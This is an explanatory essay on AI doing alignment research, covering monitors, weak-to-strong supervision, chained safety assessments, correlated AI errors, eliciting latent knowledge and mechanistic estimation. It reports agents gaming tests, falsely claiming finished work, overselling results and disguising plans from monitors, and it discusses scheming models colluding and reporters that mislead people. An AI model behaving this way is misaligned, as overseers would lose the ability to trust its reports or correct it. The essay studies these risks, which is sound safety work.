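The monitor that approved the code was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the researcher that wrote it, so one might expect it to be lenient. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models for such leniency. They found that a model tended to judge an action safer or more correct when it had just taken that action in the same conversation than when it saw the action in a new one. In one test, this made a model five times more likely to approve code that followed a malicious hidden instruction. Merely telling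 the model that it had written the code had little effect.

This is fairly good news for the August study, where the monitor was a separate agent reviewing another agent's submitted work. The eight attempts at disguise are also mildly reassuring, because agents that try to deceive a monitor are evidently not counting on it to collude with them.

But a second copy of a model has the same gaps in its knowledge as the first. If Claude Opus 4.8 fails to recognise that a public dataset contains questions from a benchmark, the copy acting as researcher may use the dataset in good faith, and the copy acting as monitor will approve it. Starting the monitor in a fresh conversation doesn't prevent this kind of correlated error, and it wouldn't prevent two copies of a scheming model from colluding.

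The final monitor was useful because it could read the agents' private reasoning, where an agent might say that it was about to disguise a plan, while the earlier monitors checked code and papers. By Mahran's test, an additional checker is worth having when it has different information in this way. A monitor from another company would improve on this further, although it might share some of the same blind spots, as the title of *Great Models Think Alike* suggests.

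### What happens without an answer key

Neither study relied on the agents' good intentions. The agents cheated in both, but the main results are still believable because the researchers had known answers to compare with, test data the agents had not seen, and methods that a person could read. This is reliance based on a track record, and it resembles how Lean checks a proof without trusting its author. But Lean's kernel applies rules that define exactly what counts as a proof, whereas a benchmark only samples the behaviour that people care about.

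The known answers also varied in reliability. For some benchmarks in the August study, another language model graded the responses. Before accepting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues read about 25 of its questions and 25 of a model's responses to check that they made sense. Much of the regress therefore ended with a few people's judgment of a few dozen examples.

Researchers could not calculate a PGR on a problem where nobody knows the right answers, because the ceiling and the student's score both depend on them. Held-out data would not help, because someone would still have to mark the responses. They could instead test a method on easier questions and argue that it will also work on harder ones, which is Carlsmith's problem of getting from level 2 to level 3.

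Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods meant for this situation. Some learn from easy questions with known answers, and others use no answers and look for judgements that are consistent with one another. These methods had done well on standard datasets, but none was reliable on any of three more realistic challenges. When asked to sort political statements by truth, most methods sorted them by political leaning, which was more prominent in the model. The other two challenges used training data in which nearly every example was harmless, and data that mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. An agent in the April study had reached 0.93 with a method that started from one of the tested techniques, contrast-consistent search.

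If the agents' methods stayed readable, people without an answer key could still reject any that obviously cheated or ignored the teacher. Reading would tell them much less about whether an honest method works, and they would need scores to find out. Wen and colleagues had expected many of the successful directions to fail, and most of the experienced researchers in the August study proposed ideas that looked sensible but did worse than the agents' methods.

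Anthropic hopes to use crisp tasks as a step toward fuzzier ones. If agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked in many areas, researchers could use it to train AI systems to evaluate fuzzier work, such as the planning of a research project. They would then have to rely on the method's record on crisp tasks to trust its results on fuzzy ones, where errors in automated research can more easily go unnoticed. The trial on Sonnet 4 suggests this is risky. A promising method failed to carry over to a different model on a similar task, and the researchers noticed only because they could still measure the result.

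In the August study, an intermediate case, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the safety gap in 60 hours, using about 2,400 examples, compared with 72% for the released model. But the score came from Petri, an automated auditor and judge like the one Leike described, and Sonnet 5 was optimizing directly against it. This is what Leike warned about, except that people can still follow the transcripts.

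### Weak models in place of people

The April result also depends on an analogy, because a small language model stood in for human overseers. Burns and colleagues gave one reason why people might be worse teachers than small models. Large models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they are good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes. A student model may therefore copy a human teacher's mistakes more easily. In the 2023 experiments, larger students copied fewer of a small model's mistakes, but they had never trained on text by that model.

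The other reason is that the human writing used to train the students probably already contained much of the necessary knowledge. A superhuman model's most important knowledge might not appear in any text, and labels from a weak teacher may elicit it less well.

Some of the newer methods also use information that people cannot supply. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses the teacher's internal activations to predict which of the teacher's labels are correct, and nobody can read such activations from a person. Several of the April agents' methods use the teacher's numerical confidence in each label. People can state how confident they are, but Recchia and colleagues found that research made participants more confident in wrong answers as well as right ones. A student can also persuade a human teacher, which could not happen in these experiments because the teacher, a small model, had finished labeling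 before the student began to learn.

There is also no reason to think that the student, a model with four billion parameters, was hiding what it knew. A scheming student could choose to answer well only where it expected people to know the answer, and its PGR would still look excellent.

So the experiments are good evidence that imperfect labels can bring out abilities a model already has, but only weak evidence that labels from people will do the same for a superhuman model. Researchers could narrow this gap with a test Burns and colleagues suggested, in which eight- and nine-year-olds supervise the strongest available models on questions whose answers adults know. The models would be trained on labels containing real human mistakes, and adults could still check the models' answers.

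## Safety assessments written by AI agents

Before a company releases a new model, somebody has to judge whether it is safe, using benchmark scores like those in the August study and the results of every other experiment on the model. Under many plans for building very powerful AI, AI agents would gradually take over this judgement too.

In May 2026, Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK government's AI Security Institute argued in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automating alignment research could end in catastrophe even if no agent is scheming. The final product of this research is what they call an overall safety assessment, which uses all the available evidence to estimate the probability that the next AI system is scheming. Nobody should deploy the system unless that estimate is low. The estimate also has to be calibrated, meaning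 that about 2% of the systems given an estimate of 2% are in fact scheming.

### Each generation vouches for the next

The plan begins with Agent 0, an AI system that can run alignment experiments and that people have confirmed is not scheming. Many copies of Agent 0 work with human researchers to align Agent 1, a somewhat more capable system, and to gather evidence about whether they have succeeded. If the assessment is good enough, people deploy Agent 1, which helps do the same for Agent 2. People hand over more of the research at each step. They hope the gap between generations stays small enough for each agent to do the research its successor requires.

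*Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the term "alignment bootstrapping" for having human-level AI do alignment work. It says the approach appears in the plans of Google DeepMind and Anthropic and in several by individual researchers. The essay also expresses doubt that companies will spend enough on alignment bootstrapping when the time comes.

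In the early stages, people write the safety assessment and agents supply much of the evidence, such as experiments in which the new model behaved well in many different situations. Later, agents also invent the metrics, propose the lines of research and write the assessments, in terms increasingly unfamiliar to people. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that human researchers would then be like a funding body reading reports on the work it has paid for.

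People check Agent 0, and each agent then vouches for the next. Each assessment has to support the claims that the next agent isn't scheming and that somebody will be able to judge its research well enough to assess the agent after that. Small risks add up along the chain. If each of ten steps had an independent 2% chance of approving a scheming agent, the chance of approving at least one would be about 18%.

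Bowkis and colleagues examine the case where everyone works honestly and the assessment is convincing but wrong. They set aside the possibility that a scheming agent sabotages the research, and the possibility that the research fails to find a solution, in which case people would at least know that they had failed.

### Judgements without an answer key

Leike drew the distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks in November 2024. Bowkis and colleagues add that many fuzzy tasks cause no trouble. Nobody can say exactly what makes a photograph a picture of a bus, but people recognise one reliably and can train an AI to do the same. Fuzzy tasks cause trouble when human judgement is systematically flawed, because an AI that learns from those judgements will learn the flaws.

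A safety assessment contains at least two such tasks. People cannot put a powerful AI in a position to do serious harm and wait to see whether it does, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests, measurements of the model's internals, and weaker models that researchers have deliberately made misbehave. The first task is to decide how much these substitutes reveal about the AI itself. The second is to combine dozens or hundreds of results into one probability, even though many of them depend on the same assumptions.

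Even tasks that seem well defined require many small judgements, so giving agents only such tasks would not avoid the problem. An agent searching a model for bad behaviour must choose which behaviour to look for, how to build the scenario, how to read an ambiguous transcript and what to put in the report. If its choices are slightly off, the experiment can run without errors and still mislead whoever relies on it.

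### Why AI errors could be harder to find than human ones

Human research also has errors, and reviewers miss many of them. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect AI research to be worse, starting with how developers train agents. If people reward work that looks right to them, training removes the kinds of mistake that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. Human scientists also want to please their reviewers, but they haven't been trained to do so on millions of examples.

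Agents also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't look for them. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model under test can read the name. A careful reviewer could learn to catch that, but would find it much harder to notice that the model had guessed it was being tested because it recognised another AI's writing style.

Copies of one model share their weights, training data and training methods, so their research is likely to contain correlated errors. They will also produce far more research, which creates more hidden connections between results and leaves less time to check each one. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that the volume of research will overwhelm human overseers long before its difficulty does. It cites Anthropic's report that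 by August 2026 Claude was leading 26% of the company's research and development. "Leading" means that Claude does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result, and the person can approve it without understanding it. The paper also found that in leading open-source AI projects, code output had risen while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line.

Finally, the alignment of very capable systems may depend on arguments that people cannot follow at all. This may be a problem only for later generations of AI systems, since people could still understand every method invented by the agents in Anthropic's April experiment.

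The effect of training for approval is already visible. Bowkis and colleagues report that when coding tasks were impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes agents that oversell their work and play down problems, mostly on large or difficult tasks. People caught the cheating on the coding tasks because they knew in advance that no honest solution existed, but nobody will know that about a safety assessment.

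### Why trial and error may not correct them

Science has progressed despite a great deal of bad judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether. They gave up the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. The mistake lasted for decades but did little harm. Researchers correct mistakes less reliably in fields whose hypotheses are harder to test, such as psychology.

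The decisive test of a safety assessment is deploying the AI. If the assessment is wrong, the result might be bad enough that nobody could try again, so Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must do these assessments well the first time.

This is more persuasive for later generations of agents than for early ones. A wrong assessment of a fairly weak agent would probably lead to an embarrassing incident that people could study, but they might learn the wrong lesson. For example, a method that depends on models revealing their plans in their written reasoning could work for several generations and then fail.

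### Ten studies with one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues worry about an agent that writes ten papers, each suggesting that its successor is safe, and all assuming the same theory of how AI models come to behave as they do. This resembles double counting, which *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) explains with Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. The paper adds that two newspapers relying on the same wire report would be somewhat better evidence, but not as good as two independent reports.

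Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the chance that the new model is scheming is 20% before anyone studies it. A safe model passes each study with probability 0.9 and a scheming model with probability 0.3, so each pass cuts the odds of scheming to a third. If the studies are independent, ten passes lower the chance of scheming to about 0.0004%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case any model, scheming or not, passes each study with probability 0.9. After ten passes, the chance that the model is scheming is about 2.4%, nearly 6,000 times higher.

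| Studies passed | Chance of scheming if the studies are independent | Chance of scheming if they share the doubtful assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.0004% | 2.4% |
| 100 | effectively zero | 2.4% |

The last column stops falling because the studies cannot distinguish a scheming model from a safe one when the theory is false. Of 1,000 equally likely hypothetical situations, the model is safe in 800 and scheming in 200, and in 20 of those 200 the theory is also false. Enough passes will rule out the other 180 scheming cases but not these 20, so the probability of scheming cannot fall below 20 out of 820, or 2.4%.

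An eleventh study of the same kind would therefore barely reduce the risk. An eleventh study that was just as accurate but did not depend on the theory would cut the risk to 0.8%. Testing the theory itself would help even more. If researchers reduced the chance that the theory is false from 10% to 1%, the risk after the original ten passes would be about 0.25%.

The assessment can go wrong in this way even if every paper is correct about everything it measured and discloses its uncertainty. The error is in the multiplication, which treats the papers as independent. An agent or person who doesn't know that the papers share an assumption has no reason to multiply differently.

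Some shared assumptions are easy to spot, as when two papers use the same technique to read a model's internals. Others involve a whole group of papers without linking any two of them. Shared assumptions can also appear suddenly. For example, if a new model learns to influence its own training, every paper that treated this as impossible fails at the same time.

### How independent AI judges are

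Research on simpler judgements suggests how much AI systems' errors overlap. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Together, the models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. On the 319 questions where all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected for independent judges with the same accuracy. Better ways of combining the votes hardly helped, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

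Kohli estimates that panels of people are about twice as independent as panels of models. This comparison overstates people's independence, because the study treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct, even if most of them had made the same mistake. The low figure for the models is more reliable, since their panel was worth only about two independent judges on another task with fixed answers.

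Assessing a model also involves predicting what it will do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some correlation is unavoidable, because forecasters with the same information will be wrong together when something surprising happens. But agents that assess the same model from the same papers would also have the same information, so their errors would be correlated for the same reason.

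Using models from different companies gives only limited protection against shared errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) studied how often two models accept the same false statement. If one model is wrong 10% of the time and the other 5%, both will be wrong 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent, and up to 5% of the time if not. Across 15 open models, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors. But it barely changed how often both accepted a falsehood, which went from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the models' internal judgements and from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. The accuracy of the two models mattered at least as much as whether they came from the same family.

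*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* both found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, a plan that gives later generations of agents more of the research would rely on agents whose work is less and less independent.

All these studies used short questions, and a panel of agents that spends weeks on experiments might do better or worse. The latest models can handle the arithmetic of overlapping evidence. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gave models problems in which two sources each supplied three reports about a hidden fact, and stated how closely the reports from one source depended on each other. Three agreeing reports count as three if their errors are independent, about 1.7 at a correlation of 0.3, and one if the reports are copies.

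When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probabilities. Shao and colleagues then told them to count each source only once, a common remedy for double counting. Both models followed the instruction perfectly, and their answers got worse because they discarded good evidence. The same instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5 worse when the reports were independent and better when they were copies. So a blanket rule against double counting doesn't solve the problem. An assessor needs to know how much the evidence overlaps, and a set of research papers would not state this as the test problems did.

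### Carlsmith's cautious optimism

Carlsmith thinks AI can safely take over much of alignment research, and he divides the research by how people can evaluate it. In what he calls "number-go-up" work, people check for improvement in a metric, such as the performance gap recovered in weak-to-strong experiments. In normal science, they ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed or what its results mean, but they keep correcting their answers with new data and mathematical checks. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue. His main example is philosophy, and he thinks humanity has a weak record of settling such questions.

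These categories depend on how people check the work rather than on how much insight it takes to produce. Relativity was an enormous conceptual advance, but it counts as normal science because physicists could test it.

Carlsmith considers a lot of alignment research to be normal science, where he thinks people have a good record. Alignment researchers have advantages over biologists, because they can repeat experiments at computer speed and directly access every part of what they study. He would automate the measurable and testable research first. People could then use this large automated workforce to find out which ways of evaluating conceptual research work.

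For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then ask physicists from other fields, who cannot judge string theory themselves, to recover the results with the AI's help. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see which methods help readers find them, or ask an AI to forecast events that happened after its training data ends. In each case somebody knows the answer, but the people using the method do not.

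Carlsmith argues that using AI to learn how to evaluate AI need not be circular, since people can build an AI that does physics without first doing much of the physics themselves. Like Leike, he first aims only for an AI about as good as the best human researchers, so incomprehensible arguments become a problem later in his plan. He also expects commercial incentives to lead companies to work on evaluating fuzzy tasks, though perhaps too late to help.

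### Where the two sides disagree

Carlsmith agrees with Bowkis and colleagues on more than their titles suggest. He says that a safety case is partly a conceptual project, since somebody must combine many kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk, and that people may not get a second try if the safety case contains a critical error. But he doesn't expect the first such assessment, for an AI at the level of top human researchers, to need so much new conceptual work that people would depend on AI to do it.

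The disagreement is partly about how far alignment experiments resemble normal science. Carlsmith relies on science's good record. Bowkis and colleagues attribute much of that record to correcting errors after the fact, which isn't possible for the most important question, whether a model will behave the same way when it has real power. Repeating an honesty experiment a thousand times would only show how the model behaves in the experiment.

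The August study gives Carlsmith limited support, because agents improved models on measurable faults. Chen and colleagues chose those faults partly because a benchmark could measure whether a fix worked, without relying on fallible human judgment. They caution in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) wants many more benchmarks of this kind so that people can concentrate on the work benchmarks don't cover. frmsaul considers it hard to quantify whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models, which is a question every assessment in the chain has to answer.

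Carlsmith therefore seems right about most individual studies, and Bowkis and colleagues seem right about the step that combines them. It is not yet known whether methods that work on fuzzy questions with known answers also work on that step. Experiments could provide evidence either way. If one method helped non-experts reach expert conclusions in string theory, philosophy and forecasting alike, it would be reasonable to expect it to work for safety assessments too. There would be much less reason to rely on any method where nobody can check the result if each field needed its own.

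Researchers could also have agents assess models whose alignment is already known because other researchers trained some of them to scheme. This could quickly reveal a false assumption shared by the studies. In the worked example, about a third of scheming models would pass all ten studies if the theory were false, compared with about six in a million if the theory were true and the studies were independent. The test would fail only if the theory held for models trained to scheme but not for models that came to scheme on their own.

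Confirming a very low risk would be much harder. To say with 95% confidence that an assessment clears no more than 2% of scheming models, people would need to test it on about 150 different ones and see them all fail. Confirming the six-in-a-million figure would take about half a million such models.

There is less evidence about how well people catch errors in AI research. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposed giving safety researchers faulty AI work without warning them and counting how many flaws they found. If they missed simple flaws, they would be unlikely to catch subtle ones. The proposal's author now thinks the design mostly doesn't work as written, though a similar test might. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a larger version, in which one team has an AI hide errors in a collection of papers and another team searches for them with AI help.

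### Proposed remedies

Bowkis and colleagues recommend practising oversight on questions that experts can judge and novices cannot. Novices use an AI and an oversight method to reach an answer, which the experts then mark. Finished research projects can serve the same purpose if the AI has never seen their results. Both approaches resemble Carlsmith's proposals. They show whether a method can raise a novice to the level of an expert, but for a sufficiently capable AI there will be no human expert to mark the answers.

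Another suggestion is to have an agent periodically produce a few new studies designed to capture the findings of hundreds of earlier ones. A separate agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the originals. The accuracy of its predictions would measure how well the new studies captured the earlier research. People would then have a few papers to check instead of hundreds, with fewer hidden connections among them.

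However, this scoring can fail to expose a false assumption shared by all the original papers. A good condensation will reproduce their false conclusions. The agent that makes the predictions may share the assumption too, and then the condensed studies can score well without stating it. Running the same test with a human reader might expose the assumption, because a person who didn't share it would be unable to make the predictions.

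Safety engineers have proposed drawing a network that links each finding to the assumptions behind it, so that doubt about one assumption lowers confidence in every finding that depends on it. In the worked example, the network would give the right answer, 2.4%, as long as somebody knew to draw the link. Debate is similarly limited, because an AI debater could object that the ten studies are not independent only if it knew what they had in common, and the judge would still have to decide how much that common factor mattered.

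Gorbett and colleagues detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask two models about a statement and its opposite, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. If both models accept both statements, they share at least one error. In the worst case, 37% of the statements that two models both accepted were false, and this check could prove that at least 11% were. But the check misses errors where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent. More consistent models will make more of their errors this way. Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector for shared errors, which worked well on familiar kinds of question but much less well on new ones.

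Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to address the volume of AI work. An independent auditor picks a piece of research and asks the people responsible for it to explain its design, process and results without help from an AI. If they can't, work on it stops until they can. The audit doesn't require them to explain a model's behavior beyond what the field already understands.

Such audits would directly address the problem of people approving work they could have understood but never read. They would not reveal an assumption that the researchers and the auditor shared. If agents produced a sound safety argument that no person could follow, it would fail the audit, and the company would have to give up either the argument or the rule.

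## Training an AI to report what another AI knows

Safety assessments mostly infer what a model will do from how it behaves in tests. If the model's calculations already contain the answer, training it to report that answer might work better. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, asked how to do this for facts that people cannot check. They wrote the report at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that has worked on the problem, or on ways around it, ever since.

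### The diamond and the camera

In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. The vault has a camera and many anti-theft devices, which are too complicated for people to operate. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show after a proposed sequence of actions. The AI searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video people would rate highly.

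Some action sequences keep the diamond safe, while others let a thief take it and leave a picture of a diamond in front of the camera. The videos look the same, so people would rate them equally. More cameras would make the trick harder, but people would have to keep adding them to protect the diamond from their own AI.

To predict the fake picture correctly, the predictor has to represent the thief's trick somewhere in its calculations. In this sense the AI "knows" about the theft, although the predicted video shows no sign of it. Christiano and colleagues propose attaching a reporter, an extra neural network component that can access the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People would not need to understand the plan, because a truthful "no" would be reason enough to reject it.

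### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious way to train a reporter is to collect situations so simple that people are sure what happened, then adjust the reporter until its answers match theirs. Christiano and colleagues describe two very different reporters that this training could produce.

The direct translator puts the predictor's internal state into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's location and checks whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the actions and the video, and answers with its prediction of what a person who saw them would believe.

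| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Answer people would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in the vault | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video perfectly | No | Yes | Yes |

If the training data contains only situations like those in the first two rows, both reporters answer every question correctly and get the same score, so training doesn't favour the honest one. Adding undetectable thefts would favour the human simulator, because people would label them "yes" and training would penalise the direct translator for being right. Any other labelling mistake also favours the human simulator, which copies it.

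People wanted a reporter because they could not judge the AI's plans, but they cannot judge the reporter either. In Anthropic's experiments with automated researchers, a bad method at least scored badly on questions with known answers. A human simulator answers all such questions correctly and goes wrong only where people would make the same mistake. Testers who know more than the people who labelled the data could expose a reporter that simulates those people, but not one that simulates the testers themselves.

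### Proposed fixes and how they fail

Christiano and colleagues look for a training method by playing a game. A builder proposes a method, and a breaker tries to describe a possible world where that method would produce a dishonest reporter. One plausible counterexample is enough to reject the method.

One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the data truthfully. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9. An observer thinks to check only numbers 12, 17 and 90, and concludes that all is well. A reporter that simulates the observer gives the wrong answer, so training penalises it. The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more diligent person, who checks all 100. This reporter passes training but still misses an attack based on some property of transistors that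 no human knows.

People could also use AI assistants to learn more about the world before they label anything. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that debate and similar methods work perfectly, so the assistants are honest. Even then, some knowledge may take fewer resources to acquire by training a network than by anything resembling science. For example, it may take far fewer resources to train a network that predicts how proteins fold than one that can also explain why. With limited resources, the assistants would leave people ignorant of some things the predictor had learned, and a reporter could simulate these better-informed people.

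Another approach is to penalise complexity. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, whereas the translator needs only a sort of dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones. If the dictionary is smaller than that model, training that favours simple reporters will produce the translator. But the dictionary has to grow as the predictor's picture of the world becomes more detailed. If the predictor reasons about fields and atoms, the dictionary needs a long series of definitions to get from those to a diamond. The model of human thinking stays the same size, so for a sufficiently advanced predictor the simulator is simpler.

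They thought penalising the amount of computation was more promising, because the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. But this penalty can also reward a bad shortcut. For example, a thief might tamper with the camera first and only then decide whether to steal the diamond. Once the tampering is complete, the reporter can already predict that people will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter that stops there and reports that the diamond is safe uses less computation than one that works out what the thief does next.

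None of these counterexamples shows that a method would fail in practice. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that its approach may miss strategies that depend on the structure of realistic models. In 2021 Christiano estimated a roughly 50% chance that a solution exists for the worst case. Nobody has found one. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, by Chen and colleagues, still gives the problem as an example of alignment work that is hard to supervise.

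### Explanations that only a program reads

The Center's researchers then asked why the camera shows a diamond, a question that does not require a trained reporter. Normally it does so because light bounces off a diamond in the vault. A program with an explanation of how the predictor normally arrives at "the camera shows a diamond" could raise an alarm whenever the same prediction came about in some other way. Xu discussed this idea, mechanistic anomaly detection, in an interview with Filan (2023). The method requires a precise account of what it means to explain a network's behaviour.

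Most researchers who study the insides of neural networks want explanations that people can read, including plain-language explanations written by AI systems. The Center doubts that people will ever fully understand a large network this way. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents a set of tiny networks trained on simple tasks. The largest one that the Center's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters, the numbers that training sets. They made a serious effort to understand one with 432 parameters and failed.

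In the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, the explanation is a formal description of the network's structure. It may be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm uses it to estimate something about the network, such as how often the network will do something catastrophic.

The Center calls such an algorithm a mechanistic estimator if it computes its answer from the network's structure, without extrapolating from tested inputs to untested ones. Suppose a network has 1,024 possible inputs, and a rough calculation suggests that its output is almost always 0. Someone then runs the network on 100 of those inputs and gets 1 every time. Ordinary sampling would put the average output at 1. A mechanistic estimator with no further information would put it at 100/1,024, or about 0.1, because it counts the 100 results and leaves the estimate for the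 other 924 inputs unchanged. Its estimate would be 1 only if it were given an explanation of why the network always outputs 1.

That makes sense for a network that might be scheming, though it seems unreasonably stubborn for an ordinary one. The Center warns in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that a highly intelligent system may not fall for the traps testers set, and anyone relying on sampling would take its good behaviour in those tests as evidence that it behaves well everywhere.

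### Matching random sampling

An estimator that ignores so much evidence needs some other way to be accurate. The matching sampling principle is the Center's conjecture that this is always possible. For any type of network, there should be a mechanistic estimator that satisfies these conditions:

- For every setting of the network's parameters, there is an explanation that is not much longer than the list of parameters.
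- With this explanation, the estimator is on average at least as accurate as running the network on N random inputs and averaging the results.
- It takes no more time than those N runs, up to a constant factor.

This has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. The Alignment Research Center therefore requires one explanation to work for a large family of questions about the network, and averages the accuracy over randomly chosen questions. The explanation is too short to list all the answers.

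Researchers hope that an estimator that matches sampling on every network will do far better on networks with a lot of structure. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million, and the explanation shows that they are independent. Multiplying the three probabilities gives a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of catastrophe. Random sampling would need about a billion billion runs to detect the catastrophe, but about three million runs are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately.

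The Center would use such estimates in training. A catastrophe would be whatever sets off a separate "catastrophe detector", perhaps a team of AI systems that investigates what a model has done. The estimator would calculate how often the model sets off the detector, and developers would train the model to lower that number. In principle, this could remove a dangerous behaviour that had never occurred during training.

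But for rare events, matching sampling is a low standard. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* gives the example of a lock that only one combination opens. Without examining the lock, anyone can guess that a random combination has zero chance of working, and be almost exactly right. If a catastrophe has a probability of one in a million, an estimator that always answers "zero" is more accurate than sampling for any N below about a million. So an estimator could meet the standard at any practical N and still be useless for telling a dangerous model from a safe one. To be useful, it has to beat sampling by a wide margin on these rare events.

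### Results so far

The clearest success concerns untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network, with random parameters. Its method estimates a network's average output without running the network on any input. It starts with a statistical description of all possible inputs, including their averages and how they vary together, and calculates how each layer changes that description, through to the output.

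They proved that for a fixed number of layers, the method eventually beats sampling as the layers get wider. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, it sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. With a budget equivalent to 5,695 random runs, sampling is less accurate than guessing a probability of zero for any event rarer than one in 5,695. The new method's typical error was below 30% for events a hundred times rarer than that.

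Wu and colleagues' mathematical error analysis was essential. When they removed two corrections it had called for, the estimates no longer improved as the networks got wider. An estimator's reasoning can therefore look sensible and still give a badly wrong estimate.

Deeper networks are harder, because small errors build up from layer to layer. In 2026 the Center held a contest open to any kind of method, and said it strongly expected the best ones to be mechanistic. The first full round used networks with 32 layers of 256 units. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) surveyed the methods that contestants had published by the time the round closed in August. The leading methods ran the network on many inputs, often carefully spaced rather than random. The best new mechanistic estimator had 77% less error than one version of Wu and colleagues' method, but still about eight times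 as much as running the network on carefully spaced inputs.

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* specified networks with 16 layers of 1,024 units for the second round, which closed in October. This should suit mechanistic methods better. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error of these methods depends on the ratio of depth to width, which fell from 1/8 to 1/64. A mechanistic win on these networks would not mean that anyone had solved the problem of depth.

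Evidence from outside this setting is mixed. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods that compete with sampling on several mathematical problems, such as estimating how many solutions a random logic puzzle has. The talk *Low probability estimation* reports that on small transformers, the type of network behind language models, methods that use the network's internals beat simple sampling but lost to more sophisticated methods that use only inputs and outputs.

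The Center had also conjectured that mechanistic estimators can always do slightly better than sampling, by a logarithmic factor. On 4 December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues announced in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that this is false. An internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample and the disproof. The original principle, which requires only that mechanistic estimators match sampling, remains open.

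The Alignment Research Center's real goal is trained networks, where it has much less to show. The Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, because every network starts out random. The inductive step would be a way to update the explanation each time training changes the network. In the Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account from June 2026, researcher Mike Winer says the Center does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find structure and put it into an explanation. He says that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

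### What would justify believing an estimate

Suppose the Center succeeds, and an estimator puts a new model's chance of causing a catastrophe at 10⁻¹⁸. Nobody can read the explanation behind this number or run enough tests to confirm it.

People could check the estimator against sampling on more common events. Wu and colleagues did this with about 17 billion random runs per network, enough to measure probabilities down to roughly one in a billion. People learn more from such a check on an estimator than on a trained reporter, because an estimator is a fixed algorithm with no aims, so it will not behave well in tests to win their confidence. They would still need an argument that an estimator that is accurate on common events is also accurate on very rare ones, as in Carlsmith's example of the physics problems.

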